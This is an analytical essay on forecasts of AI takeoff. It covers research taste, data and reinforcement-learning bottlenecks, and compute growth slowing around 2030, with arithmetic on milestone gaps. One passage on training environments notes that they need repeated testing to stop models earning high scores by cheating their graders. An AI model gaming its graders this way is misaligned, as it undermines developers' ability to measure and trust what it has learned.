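The maximum speed of research with unlimited coding labour is especially uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2 to 201 times the present speed. At the low end, automating all coding would at most double the speed of research, and going faster would require AI with better research taste or more chips.

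The date of AC itself affects takeoff too. A reader noticed that making time-horizon doublings harder lengthened the time from AC to ASI from 2.7 years to over four, although time horizon has no direct role after AC. Lifland suspected compute growth, which the model expects to slow in the 2030s, and tested this by delaying AC in two different ways:

| Change to the model | AC | ASI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
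| Later doublings of time horizon get harder | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| The present doubling time is longer | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |

The gap was the same, which fits the explanation that a later takeoff is slower because compute is growing more slowly by then. Lifland added that delaying AC also changes how efficient AI coders are when it arrives, but guessed that this mattered less.

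### Objections to the way the model treats taste

The model extrapolates human differences in research taste far beyond the human range. If a researcher three standard deviations above the median is 3.7 times as good at choosing experiments, the formula makes an AI nine standard deviations above the median about 50 times as good. Kwa saw no way to know whether this extrapolation was right.

Lifland replied that the model caps taste, so improvement eventually slows, and that a survey of 12 people supports the formula within the human range. According to their answers, a standard deviation near the top of the range is worth about as much as one nearer the middle. Lifland advised taking this with "a huge grain of salt". The survey can't support the formula outside the human range, where most of the path from SAR to ASI lies.

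Kwa also questioned using a company's average taste. The best few researchers set the direction for everyone else, so their judgement probably matters much more than their share of the staff would suggest. Lifland agreed that a different average would be better, but the team had run out of time to change it. A more faithful version would have to track how much experiment compute each person or AI controlled. The model also leaves out the possibility that people and AI have different strengths in taste, which would make them more effective together.

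Another reader objected to treating taste as a general ability that comes with effective compute. On this view, taste is a set of rules of thumb that researchers learn from seeing experiments succeed and fail. These rules go out of date, because those learned on small models may mislead researchers working on much larger ones. AI could start with everything in the textbooks, but it would need a steady supply of new experiments to keep its taste current. If so, the model underestimates the importance of experiment compute, since a shortage would reduce both the number of experiments and how well AI chooses them.

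Researchers have begun to measure AI's research taste directly, with mixed results. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported preliminary findings from P-Zero that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic tested whether AI could tell which of two research proposals human researchers would favour. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing.

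These tests probably measure different parts of research taste. Anthropic's test is scored against human judgements of proposals, so an AI with better judgement than the researchers could lose points for disagreeing with them. Tasks with checkable answers avoid that problem but may leave out the long-term choices of direction that matter most. Results from the same test on successive AI systems would be the most useful evidence for the AI Futures Model, since takeoff depends more on how fast taste improves than on its current level.

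### One scale for every ability

The model places coding, taste and general ability on a single scale, effective compute. By August 2026 the forecasters themselves increasingly doubted that one quantity of training compute could determine capability. METR's simpler model doesn't separate taste from coding, and Kwa suggests they may be the same ability applied to longer and shorter tasks.

One reader of the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argued that the scale makes the time-horizon anchor misleading. Even if AI's horizon must eventually become infinite, forecasters can't infer from that how soon AI will be able to replace programmers, because it describes how the measurement relates to capability. A rapidly rising horizon might only mean that the measurement has stopped being informative. Lifland replied that an extremely long horizon would itself be strong evidence of an AC. The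 dispute matters less now that most of the weight has moved to coding uplift, which is closer to the definition of AC.

Another criticism is that extrapolating against effective compute may work less well than extrapolating a straight line over time. One commenter compared the model with a forecast of computer chips made in 1990. Time predicted chip progress slightly better than cumulative investment did, so a forecaster who adjusted for investment would have done worse. Kokotajlo asked why a moderate change in investment wouldn't alter the trend somewhat if a massive change would break it. Another participant cited a 2013 comparison of 62 technologies, in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. Both methods worked almost equally well because production usually grew exponentially. They would give very different forecasts if compute growth slowed sharply,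 so the long record of straight-line trends is weak evidence about that case.

### Many parameters, little data

The forecasters acknowledge that data support only some of the parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Several important values come from interviews with or surveys of about a dozen people or fewer, who had to imagine working with ten times the compute or unlimited coding labour. Halstead responds to complaints about the number of parameters by saying that a handful of them determine most of the results, and that anyone who disagrees can change them on the model's website.

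Kwa built METR's model with eight parameters. It leaves out time horizon, does not model research taste separately, and assumes that AI never fully automates AI research. Its median date for 99% automation of AI research was still 2032, and in most runs research output by 2035 was 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. The date depended most on the difficulty exponent β and the amount of progress needed to automate more tasks.

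This suggests that the forecast of powerful AI in the early 2030s doesn't depend on the more elaborate parts of the AI Futures Model, though Kwa borrowed many of the underlying guesses from similar models. The simpler model can't be used to test the forecast for the path from SAR to ASI, because it leaves out the superhuman research taste that drives that stage. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more at that point than better parameter values.

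## Data as an input to takeoff

The AI Futures Model has no separate term for data and assumes that data will keep pace with algorithms, but Eli Lifland isn't sure it will. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast, Lifland moved the median date for the Automated Coder (AC) from late 2030 to mid-2032. His two main reasons were possible data bottlenecks and unknown mistakes in the model.

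*GATE* leaves out data too. Its technical paper warns that this omission could make the model's automation dates too early and suggests adding data as a complement to compute.

Forecasts still depend on data when the model's equations leave it out. Epoch AI suspects that much of what is measured as software progress comes from better data. If so, extrapolating that progress assumes that data will keep improving as fast as before. The kind of data determines whether that is possible.

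### Natural text

Language models learn first from text, which companies count in tokens (words or parts of words). Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) puts the stock of public human-written text at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts only about 10¹³ tokens of high-quality text, and training sets are already near that size.

The stock of web text grows slowly. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that supplies much of the text for training, holds over 300 billion web pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month. That is 12–20% a year, and AI now writes some of the new pages. Training sets have grown much faster, 2.7-fold a year according to *AI in 2030* and 3.7-fold according to Epoch AI's page on dataset trends.

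How much text a training run can use depends on the model's design. Training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each adjustable number that the model uses on that token:

*training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens*

Sparse models use only a small share of their parameters on any one token. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay on the coming "data wall", estimates that a very sparse model such as DeepSeek-V3 might learn most efficiently from around 240 tokens per active parameter, compared with 20 to 40 for older designs. At that ratio, the ideal number of tokens is √(40 × training compute in FLOP). A run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which the essay describes as possible in 2026, would need 400 trillion tokens. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 would need 1,400 trillion, more than the top of Epoch AI's range for all public text.

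Companies can get more out of the text they have by training on it repeatedly. About five passes work nearly as well as one pass over five times as much text, and up to 15 passes still help somewhat. But the experiments behind these figures used less than a trillion tokens. One reader of the essay suspected that much larger datasets already repeat the same ideas in different words, so further passes would add little. A company can also choose a less sparse model, which needs fewer tokens but uses compute less efficiently.

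Images, audio and video might enlarge the stock of training data tenfold, although a video frame contains less meaning than a paragraph of text. If training sets keep growing 2.7-fold a year, training on the same text five times would delay the shortage by about 19 months, and a tenfold larger stock would delay it by about 28 months. AI workers can find and clean neglected text, but neither they nor more chips can increase the amount of text people have written.

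### Synthetic data

More compute can produce more synthetic data, which is data generated by AI. According to *AI in 2030*, DeepSeek's R1 model needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers to generate trillions of tokens for its training in reasoning. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion tokens a day for all purposes. That is about 36 trillion tokens a year, as many as in the dataset Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen 3.

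The hard part is knowing which of these tokens are worth learning from. In mathematics or programming, a model can try a problem many times and keep the answers that pass a check. Research plans can't be checked this way, and an AI judge may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the plan. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) warns that models trained on AI-written text may reinforce its errors and forget less common information. Developers are trying to train separate models to check this kind of work.

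Writing and checking synthetic data also takes compute, so a company that uses it to ease a data shortage has fewer chips left for experiments. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) cites guesses that data generation already takes about 20% of AI companies' compute.

### Tasks for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. The model works inside an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a code repository with a bug in it. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026 and concluded that making good tasks and environments had become a key bottleneck. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. A faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000, though one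 copy may be used for hundreds of tasks.

Tasks and compute are complements, because a company needs both and a bad task wastes the compute spent on it. In an example from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, a model attempts a task 64 times. Each attempt takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, so the task uses $480 of compute in one training run and $2,400 over five. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in persuading companies to buy expensive ones, but the arithmetic holds for any supplier.

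Training tasks also become less useful as a model improves. A model learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always passes, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding tasks once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. The faster AI improves, the sooner a company needs harder tasks, so takeoff would increase demand for them.

The need for human expertise limits the supply of environments. Companies need specialists to design tasks, managers to supervise the specialists, and many rounds of testing to stop models from earning high scores by cheating. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for AI developers, told the publication Transformer that some fields have very few top experts to hire, and that rushing the work produces "slop".

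Spending gives a rough idea of how fast this supply is growing. Mercor pays specialists to produce training data and evaluate models. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. Growth was faster by June, when monthly revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion. By comparison, Epoch AI finds that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Mercor's revenue is a weak guide to the amount of data because it reflects prices as well as quantities and leaves out the tasks that AI companies build themselves.

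AI labour could relieve this bottleneck by building environments, writing tasks and looking for ways to cheat the graders. Early results were poor. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people were using AI to make buggy copies of websites that were useless for training.

### What a data term would do

To add data to a takeoff model, let *D* be the amount of training compute that a company's data can put to good use. For the sparse models above, *D* would be the square of the number of tokens, divided by 40. For reinforcement learning, it would be the number of tasks multiplied by the compute worth spending on each. If compute and data are useful only in fixed proportions, effective compute becomes

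*E = S × min(C, D)*

where *S* is software efficiency and *C* is training compute. While *C* is the smaller of the two, extra data adds nothing. Once *C* overtakes *D*, extra training compute adds nothing, and effective compute grows only as fast as software efficiency and data allow.

Suppose that every year software efficiency triples, training compute quadruples and *D* doubles. As in the earlier illustration, AC is 2 orders of magnitude of effective compute away, and the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is 1 beyond that.

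| Assumption about data | AC arrives | SAR arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data never limits training | Year 1.9 | Year 2.8 | 0.9 years |
| Data already limits training | Year 2.6 | Year 3.9 | 1.3 years |
| Data could support four times today's training compute | Year 1.9 | Year 3.1 | 1.2 years |

In the last case, training compute catches up with the data after two years, just after AC arrives. AC arrives on time, so an observer could not tell from its date that the next stage will be slower.

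Fixed proportions probably make the change too abrupt. With a CES function, the slowdown would be gradual and companies could partly make up for missing data with compute. If useful synthetic data grew in step with compute, *D* would keep up with *C* and the limit would never bind. A forecaster who added *D* would also have to take the gains from better data out of *S* to avoid counting them twice.

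### Learning from less

AI could also learn from less data. Transformer gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars needed vastly more practice. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would raise *D* without any new text or tasks. If it could also keep learning on the job, which researchers call continual learning, its everyday work would provide training data.

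Daniel Kokotajlo considers data efficiency and continual learning the two most plausible limitations of current AI. In December 2025 he thought AI might match humans at both within a few years, but he would not have been very surprised if AI had so far made only a small fraction of the progress needed.

Without abilities such as research taste, full research automation could take longer than progress in automated coding suggests. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that coding data is abundant, while data demonstrating good research taste is much scarcer. What AI learns from one kind of task also still transfers poorly to others. If that continues, companies may have to make training data for most parts of AI research, perhaps by recording researchers' screens.

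*Long form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years*, a critique of the *AI 2027* forecasts, places the delay earlier, before a superhuman coder exists. Obstacles take longer to overcome then because people still do most of the research. But Barber and Denain's interviewees named code and mathematics as the fields with the most training environments, so the argument is more convincing for research taste than for coding.

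Kokotajlo doubts that AI needs human-level learning to speed up research dramatically. A company could pool what thousands of deployed copies learn, which might make up for each copy's inefficient learning. Large collections of notes, regular retraining and quickly built environments might substitute for continual learning. He expects better learning methods to follow soon after research speeds up.

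### Before and after full research automation

Forethought argues that data won't be a lasting bottleneck, because software progress means reaching the same capability with less compute and less data. A software intelligence explosion therefore doesn't require ever more data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. Forethought still expects two problems to slow the explosion.

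Improvements in data may slow once AI passes human level, because no human expert can demonstrate work better than the best humans do. Companies now improve their data largely by filtering out bad text, paying specialists and copying real software. Above human level, AI would have to create better examples itself, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training on the result. The slowdown may be small, since data in many areas has already been approaching the level of the best humans, and software progress may not have slowed in those areas.

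The other problem is what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". AI learned today's methods from millions of human-written explanations and programs. When AI invents a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind current language models, no such material will exist for the new design. A few papers by the inventor won't be enough to teach it to the next AI model, which will need a lot of data, so the company would have to generate a large and varied set of examples. AI that had matched human researchers could fall behind them again when working with its own inventions.

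Forethought argues that research would still accelerate, because these problems make every step harder by about the same factor. If three steps would have taken 8, 6 and 4.5 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, so each step is still shorter than the last. But this depends on the factor staying constant. If each doubling of software efficiency would otherwise take 7% less time than the last, a factor that grew by 8% per doubling would cancel the acceleration. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant factor, but no measurements.

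Data from fields other than AI research matters most after SAR, because the later milestones are about general ability. Forethought expects automated researchers to invent a learning method so efficient that they could gather the necessary data in a few months. Learning methods transfer well between fields, even though trained skills don't. AlphaZero, for example, used the same method to master chess and Go.

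Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, disagrees. He told Transformer that much of the data doesn't exist, because the knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and more time to learn how to use the material. He thinks such delays could stretch takeoff by several years. He sees the same problem in AI research, where some skills, such as running huge computing clusters, take real-world experience to learn.

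Nobody has measured how fast useful data would grow between AC and SAR, or between SAR and ASI. Between AC and SAR, human experts can still write tasks and judge the AI's choice of experiments, but they work at human speed. After SAR, AI could make tasks much faster, though people would be less able to tell whether the tasks were any good. Useful data would grow faster after SAR if AI's own tests proved reliable. Otherwise, growth could slow just as AI was using up its tasks fastest. There isn't yet enough evidence to say which is more likely.

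## Why compute growth is expected to slow around 2030

Compute is easier to measure than useful data. Forecasters can use chip sales, building permits and company accounts to estimate fairly well how fast it has been growing. The same records suggest that this growth can't last, because the largest AI companies have been adding compute faster than the world's total compute has grown, and the main buyers of chips have been raising their spending faster than their income.

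### Growth rates in 2026

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI also tracks capital spending and operating cash flow (the cash a business brings in before investment) at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle.

| What grows | Growth per year |
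|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× (90% interval 4–6×) |
| OpenAI's total computing power | 4× |
| World's stock of AI computing power | 3× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× |
| Capital spending of the five companies | 1.7× |
| Operating cash flow of the five companies | 1.23× |

Unless training runs get longer, training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips only until training's share of those chips reaches a ceiling, as it does in Davidson's model. Similarly, a company's compute can grow faster than the world's only until the company's share reaches a ceiling. Growth in training compute and company compute must therefore eventually slow, unless the chip supply and the world's compute start to grow faster.

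Companies don't regularly publish how much compute they use for experiments, but the AI Futures Project estimates that it has been growing about threefold a year at the leading company, while human labour has been growing about twofold. Epoch AI's employee counts, which include more than researchers, grew about 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold at Anthropic. Anthropic's compute bill has grown faster still, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

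### The projection in the AI Futures Model

If AGI has not arrived by 2030, the AI Futures Project expects growth in experiment compute to have slowed by then from about threefold to twofold a year (0.48 to 0.30 orders of magnitude), and growth in human labour from about twofold to 1.5-fold (0.30 to 0.18). Earlier AGI could change this forecast by attracting far more investment or doing much of the work of expanding chip production itself.

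In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* called the input series for this projection rough and noted that the forecasters had not revised them since December 2025. By then Brendan Halstead had become more optimistic about capital spending, as had Wall Street analysts, whose consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026). The projection is therefore probably too low for the next year or two, but this is weaker evidence that it is too low for 2030.

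If an AI company doubles its staff every year, it will have 32 times as many people after five years, and there may not be enough good researchers to hire. A lack of money probably won't slow hiring, since Anthropic and OpenAI earn roughly $14 million and $6.5 million per employee, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

### Gains that companies can make only once

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 to longer training runs, and calls runs much longer than a year unlikely under current conditions. If the current trend continues, runs will reach a year in about 2029. If they then stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about threefold a year instead of fivefold, unless companies expanded their clusters faster or spread each run across more sites.

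The largest developers can also take a bigger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. With competition from Google, Meta and xAI, their share would stop growing sooner.

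After that, the leading companies could grow only as fast as the whole industry. How much the industry would have to spend depends on how quickly chips improve:

*growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar*

Epoch AI finds that AI chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year. Suppose the industry spends $1 trillion in 2027:

| Growth in compute bought | Growth in spending needed | Spending in 2030 |
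|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 2.7× a year | $19 trillion |
| 3× | 2.0× | $8 trillion |
| 2.5× | 1.7× | $4.7 trillion |
| 2× | 1.3× | $2.4 trillion |
| 1.49× | none | $1 trillion |

If compute grew fourfold a year, spending on it would reach roughly a sixth of the world's present economic output by 2030. Even at today's pace, with chip purchases growing 2.5-fold a year, spending would reach nearly $5 trillion. Twofold annual growth, the AI Futures Project's figure for experiment compute, would still require spending to more than double in three years. Actual costs would be somewhat higher than these estimates because buildings and power equipment don't improve as fast as chips.

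Compute would keep growing for years even if spending stopped rising, because each year's purchases add to the existing stock. If purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then went flat, the stock would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, before settling near 1.5-fold. These figures assume that no chips wear out.

### Money

Spending is still rising quickly. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. With SpaceX included, the total for 2026 could reach $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and several banks expect AI capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

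Contracts already cover a lot of future spending. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary of a count by Bloomberg, puts the commitments of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle at over $3 trillion, with $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Alphabet's commitments are nearly eight times what they were a year earlier. These contracts make a sudden stop in spending less likely, but the total is a poor guide to spending in any one year, because some of Meta's leases run for 30 years and some of the money is not for data centres.

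The companies' own income can't support this growth for long. Epoch AI calculated in June that the five companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all invested more cash than their operations generated. Their trends had implied that Alphabet wouldn't reach that point until the first quarter of 2027, and Meta until the third. If capital spending and cash flow kept growing at their recent rates, spending in 2030 would be about 3.6 times cash flow. The companies would have to fund nearly three-quarters of that spending from savings, lenders and shareholders.

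Shareholders have started to worry about the spending. On 30 October 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost over $1 trillion in market value, partly for this reason and partly because the chipmaker Intel issued a weak forecast.

In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. It traces nearly $50 billion of debt for chips and data centres that Anthropic will use, under a programme Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. The chip designer Broadcom promised to cover part of any losses on $30 billion of the debt, most of which pays 5.75% interest. Lenders asked for 8.5% on a smaller portion without that promise, but that portion is also repaid last. Epoch AI's conclusion seems right for the next year or two, but the case also shows how much AI companies depend on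 richer suppliers to guarantee their debts, and those suppliers can't guarantee unlimited amounts.

AI companies also have to guess how much compute they will need, because they often buy capacity before they know the demand (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026). They lose customers if they buy too little, but excess capacity reduces their profits, and overestimating demand costs more as purchases get larger.

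### Chip production

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a working unit, as bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. Supply can still grow in bursts. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

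The factories that make the processors may become a tighter limit. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* estimated in 2025 that AI chips used only 5–10% of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of them. AI could therefore grow by taking capacity from phones and other products. The commenter divided the yearly growth in training compute into performance per unit of chip area, chip area produced for AI, and the share of chips used in one training run:

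*1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5 ≈ 3.3*

If chip production for AI grows 1.65-fold a year and TSMC's total capacity stays the same, AI's share of that capacity will reach half between mid-2028 and the end of 2029. Another commenter expected factory capacity to become a problem around 2028. After that, production can grow only as fast as companies build factories. The first commenter guessed that production would then grow 1.3-fold a year and performance 1.2-fold, for combined growth of 1.56-fold a year.

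The timing of the slowdown is hard to predict. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that chips with the computing power of 20 million to 400 million Nvidia H100s could be available for training in 2030. Compute growing 2.5-fold a year would take more than three years to go from the bottom of that range to the top.

### Power

A data centre needs electricity as well as chips. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects to have a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity growth slows from threefold to 2.5-fold a year.

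Better chips partly make up for slow growth in power, because they do more computation per watt. Since 2024, the record for power in a single data centre has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest known site in November 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2, with computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Unless someone builds a larger site first, the doubling time for computing capacity will lengthen to about 11 months.

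This wouldn't limit total compute directly, since companies can spread their work over many sites. But each site needs a grid connection or its own power plant, and large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

### Construction lead times

Second and Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, argue that larger projects also slow growth by making investors wait longer for results. They define lead time as the time between planning a project to build an AI model and deploying the model. Their estimates rise with the size of the investment:

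| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

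As a rough rule, every tenfold increase in investment adds a year to lead times. Investors probably won't finance a thousandfold increase at once, because overestimating the returns would be ruinously expensive. They are more likely to pay for one stage and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Each stage takes longer than the last, so the delays accumulate. Second and Ho estimate that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace someone would build a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with lengthening lead times it would take until about 2035.

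The first year of evidence is mixed. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, which fits the estimates. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Yet AI companies' spending on compute sped up. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

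One explanation is that companies don't always finish one stage before starting the next. Anthropic's partners raised money for five data centres in parallel, with several developers who already had sites and power connections. Lenders relied on contracts for future rent instead of waiting to see what the finished buildings earned. This weakens the argument as it applies to data centres, but the objection is weaker for chip factories, where each project costs far more. Second and Ho are confident that growth will slow, but they allow that the added delay could be half as long as they estimate.

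### Can the trend last until 2030?

*AI in 2030*, which Epoch AI wrote for Google DeepMind in 2025, argues that training compute can keep growing at its present pace until 2030, when the largest models would use 1,000 times as much as those of 2025. Epoch AI thinks the most credible reasons growth could depart from that pace are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or power, and the automation of AI research.

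*Slowdown After 2028* predicts that the slowdown will start earlier. It assumes that a training system costs roughly $25 billion in 2026 and that this cost rises 2.35-fold a year, to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. It argues that the 2028 system is just about affordable, but that anyone is unlikely to pay for the 2030 one unless AI has become enormously profitable. Once spending stops rising, training compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, because computation gets cheaper. At that rate, it would take another 22 years to repeat the 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028.

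*AI in 2030* puts the cost of a cluster in 2030 at only about $200 billion, compared with $770 billion in *Slowdown After 2028*. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how long a training run lasts. The run implied by *AI in 2030* is similar in size, at about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or a thousand times the compute of Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run. Extending the trend in *Slowdown After 2028* gives about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but the $770 billion system would finish its run in three and a half months. If the run lasted a year, it would need about 30% as many chips, at a cost of roughly $225 billion.

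Amazon and Alphabet each planned to spend around $200 billion in 2026, though across many sites and purposes, so a cluster costing that much looks possible by 2030. But extending training runs to a year gives a company only a one-time increase in compute, so even on Epoch AI's figures, the trend in compute growth would be hard to sustain much beyond 2030.

The share of the world's chips used in a single training run points to a similar date. *AI in 2030* put this share at about 2.5% in 2025. With clusters growing fivefold a year and runs staying the same length, it would reach 25% in 2028 if the world's stock of chips grew 2.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI expected at the time, or in early 2030 if the stock kept tripling each year. Longer runs would push these dates back.

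The case for growth until 2030 is therefore reasonably strong for training compute but weaker for experiment compute. Longer training runs don't add experiment compute, and a company that gives a growing share of its chips to training has a smaller share left for testing ideas. Second and Ho also distinguish the two, and expect training compute to keep growing fivefold for another year or two after a company's total compute begins to slow. Growth in experiment compute could therefore fall to twofold by 2030 even if the training trend lasts almost as long as Epoch AI expects.

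### What could speed growth up again

Compute growth would rise most quickly if AI brought in much more revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. If it then tripled every year, it would reach about $1.3 trillion in 2029. That would pay for much more hardware, though a large part would go on serving customers. Building a gigawatt-scale data centre also takes about two years, so an unexpected surge in revenue in 2028 would mostly add compute in 2030, unless companies had ordered ahead.

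Lower prices could also help sustain compute growth. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* thought that competition might remove most of Nvidia's profit margin and cut the cost of data centres by 30–60%. The essay's author replied that even a 60% cut would shorten the 22 years by less than three, because prices can fall this way only once.

AI could make a more lasting difference by designing better chips. As in *GATE*, the gains reach only newly bought chips, so they matter more when purchases are growing quickly. If a new design suddenly doubled performance per dollar after purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year, the world would have 60% more compute after one year than otherwise. If spending had been flat for a long time, it would have a third more. Factories also need time to switch to a new design. Performance per dollar barely changed through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's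 Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending.

Data centres may be easier to speed up than chip factories. SpaceX's AI company, xAI, finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Robots might shorten construction further, but Second and Ho call this very speculative. The specialised machines for a chip factory take 12 to 18 months just to arrive, and an upgrade takes about two years in all. A new factory takes around three years to build, and permits can add more time.

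These delays matter most if takeoff is short. If AI companies ordered a new chip factory on the day an Automated Coder (AC) arrived, and automation halved the usual construction time of four to five years, the factory would start producing chips more than two years later. A takeoff of a year or two would rely almost entirely on factories already built or planned. In a longer takeoff, automated industry could make up for the slowdown in human investment. Halstead thinks that including this feedback in the AI Futures Model would make a gap of five years or more between AC and Top-Expert-Dominating AI quite unlikely.

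## How slower input growth delays milestones and widens the gaps

Suppose that getting from one milestone to the next takes 27 times as much of some input. If the input triples every year, the gap lasts three years. If it only doubles, the gap lasts log 27 / log 2, or about 4.8 years. The AI Futures Project expects growth in experiment compute to slow from roughly the first rate to the second by 2030, unless AGI comes first. The length of the gap therefore depends on when it begins:

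| The gap begins | Length of the gap |
|---|---|
| Three years before growth slows | 3.0 years |
| Two years before | 3.6 years |
| One year before | 4.2 years |
| When growth slows, or later | 4.8 years |

The table treats the slowdown as sudden, but a gradual one has much the same effect. The delay to any one milestone depends on how long after the slowdown it was due:

*delay = years from the slowdown to the old arrival date × (old growth / new growth − 1)*

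Growth is measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, so the last factor is 0.48/0.30 − 1, or a little under 0.6. A milestone due one year after the slowdown comes seven months late, and one due five years after it comes almost three years late.

Slower growth also delays the late end of a forecast more than the early end. If a milestone needs between 27 and 729 times today's input, it arrives in three to six years if input triples every year. If input only doubles each year after the first three, the range becomes three to 7.8 years. Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder (AC) was lopsided in this way, with a 10% chance by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 10% chance of a date after 2085. Slower input growth explains only part of that long tail, because he also allowed for mistakes in the model and a shortage of data.

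### A model in which compute sets the pace

To apply this arithmetic to real forecasts, we need to know how capability depends on the inputs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked this out for time horizon at 50% and 80% success rates in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model needs only three assumptions.

First, time horizon (*H*) depends only on effective compute, which is software efficiency (*S*) times training compute (*C*). Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Then

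*growth of H = γ × (growth of C + growth of S)*

Second, software follows the usual growth law, but experiment compute (*K*) is the only research input. Researchers don't appear in the equation at all:

*dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) × K^λ*

In the steady state, software efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the time it takes to reach this state because inputs grow so quickly that half of the adjustment happens within months.

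Third, training and experiments each take a fixed share of the company's research compute, so they grow at the same rate as the total. Putting the three together gives

*growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute*

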